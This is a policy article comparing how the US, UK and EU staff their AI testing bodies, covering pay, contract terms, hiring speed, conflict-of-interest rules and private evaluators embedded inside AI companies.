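The median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000 a year, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The highest salary the US centre has recently advertised is under $200,000. Governments have found ways round some of their own pay and hiring rules, but several of these involve short contracts. Testers on short contracts will soon need another job, often at one of the companies whose models they tested.

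### What governments offer

The US pay range in the table comes from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a February job advertisement. The British terms come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for people to attack AI safeguards. The EU terms come from the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). That call lists no salary, so the table uses basic pay for the same group of grades at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service.

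| | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $121,785–$197,200 | £65,000–£145,000 | About €53,000–€77,000, before allowances |
| Contract | Up to four years in one recent notice | No fixed term in the advertisement | One year, extendable to six in total |
| Nationality | US citizens | Potentially any | EU citizens |
| Hiring process | Direct hire; about three weeks to apply | Up to six stages, including a technical test | Applications by 8 September 2026 for jobs in 2027 |
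| Security | Suitability check; some posts need a clearance | Criminal record and baseline checks; eligibility for a counter-terrorism check preferred | Character references |

At $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's top salary is almost the same as the US centre's, and its junior salaries are much lower, so pay doesn't explain why Britain has built the larger team. UK AISI can offer interesting work, including attacking several companies' unreleased models, and staff can publish research without having to support a product. It can also hire foreigners, which the US centre can't. For one cyber post, the US centre also required applicants to hold a top-secret clearance already, which probably excluded most people working at AI companies.

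The US centre, CAISI, has also stopped advertising for staff. Its careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six of its teams as not hiring, including the one that tests for jailbreaks and hijacking. UK AISI was accepting applications for jobs as jailbreak testers until the same day.

Singapore has less need to hire testers on a civil service pay scale because its AI Safety Institute is at a university and private firms do much of the country's testing.

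### Ways round civil service limits

US agencies normally have to rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets them skip both steps when they face a severe shortage of candidates, and the government has approved it for technical AI jobs until 2028. It speeds up selection but doesn't raise pay. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the federal personnel office. But Mahmood puts the usual limit on total pay at $250,600, about half what the median engineer earns at an AI company.

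People hired this way may have little job security. Under a notice for the centre's Frontier Assessment team, CAISI could require a trial year, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own needs and the government's goals as well as the person's work. This makes it easier to remove a poor tester, but managers could also drop a good one whose results embarrassed the government. There is no evidence that the centre has done so, but the possibility might still make a new recruit hesitate to report that an American model's safeguards had failed.

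The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. The home organisation can keep paying the person's usual salary and share the cost with the agency. Assignments normally last up to two years and can be extended for two more. The agency gets a specialist quickly but loses them when the assignment ends. The home organisation may also have its own interest in AI policy, as some funders of fellowships do. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre also uses guest researchers and works with non-profits.

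AI companies can't lend staff under the Act. Mahmood wants to expand a Pentagon exchange scheme that accepts people from private firms. He also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their company jobs. The reserve could attract people who would never accept a federal salary, but a reservist might test a competitor's unreleased model and return to their own company the following week.

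Britain tops up civil service salaries with a technical allowance. At UK AISI's highest level, base pay is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute can therefore pay its testers far more than the base without raising pay for other officials. But its 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base, which comes to about £21,600 a year at that level. It would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted too. The allowance is probably also easier to cut than salary, so it depends on ministers continuing to treat AI testers as a special case.

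The AI Office plans to recruit contract agents, who work for a fixed term and don't have to pass the competitions for permanent officials. The Commission expects to have about 40 of these jobs in 2027 if the budget allows. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so only some of the new hires will be testers. Someone who started in January 2027 could stay as a contract agent only until the end of 2032, even if a case that depended on their tests was still open.

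### The EU's vacant posts

The AI Office has struggled most to fill its senior technical posts. Its AI Safety unit had no permanent head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse was appointed (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy.

The Commission took even longer to fill the post of lead scientific adviser, announcing Alessandro Abate's appointment about 20 months after applications closed. By then the office could fine the companies whose models he would help to assess.

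The Commission had looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own staff, MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued that few officials would have the right scientific credentials, and warned that without a well-qualified adviser the AI Office would struggle to attract other scientists. The Commission eventually chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, whose research is on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

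Recruitment was slow for less senior jobs too. Transformer reported in 2025 that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI that year. The office had also recruited from UK AISI, but the EU was less able than the UK to absorb the loss of staff.

The citizenship rule shrinks the pool of candidates further. EU employment rules allow exceptions, but the July call for contract agents doesn't offer one. The office has also felt pressure to balance nationalities, although András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted any formal quota existed. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) refers to a list of under-represented member states, so the balance apparently matters for at least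 some vacancies.

An exception to the eligibility rules would help, but it wouldn't address the loss of European specialists who are already eligible. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. Faster offers might persuade some of them to take EU jobs, and the Commission could speed up hiring without changing the law.

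By late 2026 the Commission had filled both senior posts, but its new procedure for contract agents still looks slow. Applicants who met the September deadline were added to a database, and the office may invite them to a test or an interview. Even someone who starts on the first working day of 2027 will have waited almost four months.

### Shares, recusal and the next job

People who know how to attack frontier models have often worked for an AI company or may want to. UK AISI's advertisement for jailbreak testers mentions colleagues who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three companies receive the team's findings. Such testers know how companies build their safeguards, but they may also own shares in those companies, have friends there or later work for one of them.

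The main US conflict-of-interest rules are in federal criminal law and the ethics regulations for government employees. The EU's are in its Staff Regulations, which also cover contract agents.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | It is a crime for employees to work on a specific matter that affects their own finances or a company with which they are negotiating a job. For a year, they should also generally avoid cases involving a former employer unless their agency clears them | Staff must report a personal interest that could impair their independence, and their institution can take them off the matter |
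| Shares | No general ban. Staff with a conflict can sell, stay out of the matter or seek a waiver; the law exempts small holdings in listed companies | Staff may not hold an interest in a company that their institution supervises or deals with if it could impair their independence |
| Next job | Staff can join a company at once, but may never represent it to the government on a specific case they worked on. Senior staff also face a one-year limit on contacting their old agency | For two years, staff must report new jobs. The institution can forbid one that relates to their last three years' work and could conflict with its interests |

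AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and Mahmood says having to sell most of them discourages people from joining the government. The US exemption for small holdings doesn't cover shares in private companies, so even a modest stake in an AI start-up can prevent a tester from working on its models.

Recusals are hard for a small team to absorb. Suppose a centre has six jailbreak testers, two of whom have just left OpenAI and two Anthropic. Normally, only four can work on each company's models, and only two can work on a comparison of both. The agency can clear the others to take part, but that gives a company or a critic an easy reason to question the result.

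The rules on later jobs differ more. An American tester could spend months attacking a company's safeguards and join that company soon afterwards, as long as they stopped the testing before negotiating the job. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules can delay or restrict a civil servant's new job for up to two years after they leave. The EU could block a tester from joining a company they had tested, but its contract agents have to leave eventually, and fewer would apply if the Commission regularly kept them from their most likely employers. It would be fairer to pay departing testers to wait a few months before joining a company they had just tested, and this would cost little because so few people are involved.

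Outsiders can't easily check whether these rules work. Staff hired under the US centre's notice must report their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year after, but the reports are confidential. The EU publishes the declarations of its Scientific Panel members, though they work only part-time.

Companies can also help government testers without anyone changing jobs. When Anthropic was negotiating the return of Fable 5, it promised to provide staff to work alongside the government's testers and computing power for the government's research. Such staff could save the testers days of work by explaining how a classifier is built, but if they stay on Anthropic's payroll, they may not be bound by the rules for federal employees. To keep the results credible, the government's own staff should choose the attacks and write the findings, and the centre should publish what help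 it accepted.

In 2026 the European Commission drew conflict-of-interest complaints when it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI, an advisory role. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported that Siemens had helped roll back the AI Act weeks earlier, and that critics accused the Commission of giving industry lobbyists influence over policy.

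Four civil society organisations complained about the appointment to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *Da administração da Siemens para Bruxelas?* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (European Ombudsman, 2026) lists the case under failures to deal properly with conflicts of interest and to be transparent. The Ombudsman can criticise the appointment but can't cancel it. An envoy for industrial AI does quite different work from someone who tests safeguards, but the case could affect how carefully the Commission checks the next outsider it wants to appoint.

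### Private evaluators inside AI companies

Private evaluators can avoid government pay scales and nationality rules, and some now work inside the companies they assess. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners based at the bank they supervise. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

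OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each agrees on a scope with OpenAI and can examine jailbreak safeguards only if that scope allows it. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but an evaluator based inside the company may also be able to see how it uses the results.

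METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report shows why such access is useful. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Readers who can't see the removed passages can at least learn whether an outsider who has seen them finds Anthropic's argument convincing.

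But redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a published assessment. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

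Government testers usually see less of a company than METR's staff see at Anthropic, where they can follow the company's work between releases. UK AISI has had deep access to OpenAI's safeguards, but that access was for particular tests under a voluntary agreement, and the institute went 17 days without access to new American models in 2026. METR's staff also have a clearer right to publish than the US centre's testers appear to have, since the centre apparently never published a report on the Fable 5 safeguards it tested.

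Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand records and order changes, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company. The EU's AI Office has powers closer to a bank regulator's and can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It could give private evaluators the legal backing they lack, and could itself set the scope of their work. It would have to avoid appointing people to assess a company that had already hosted them in its offices.
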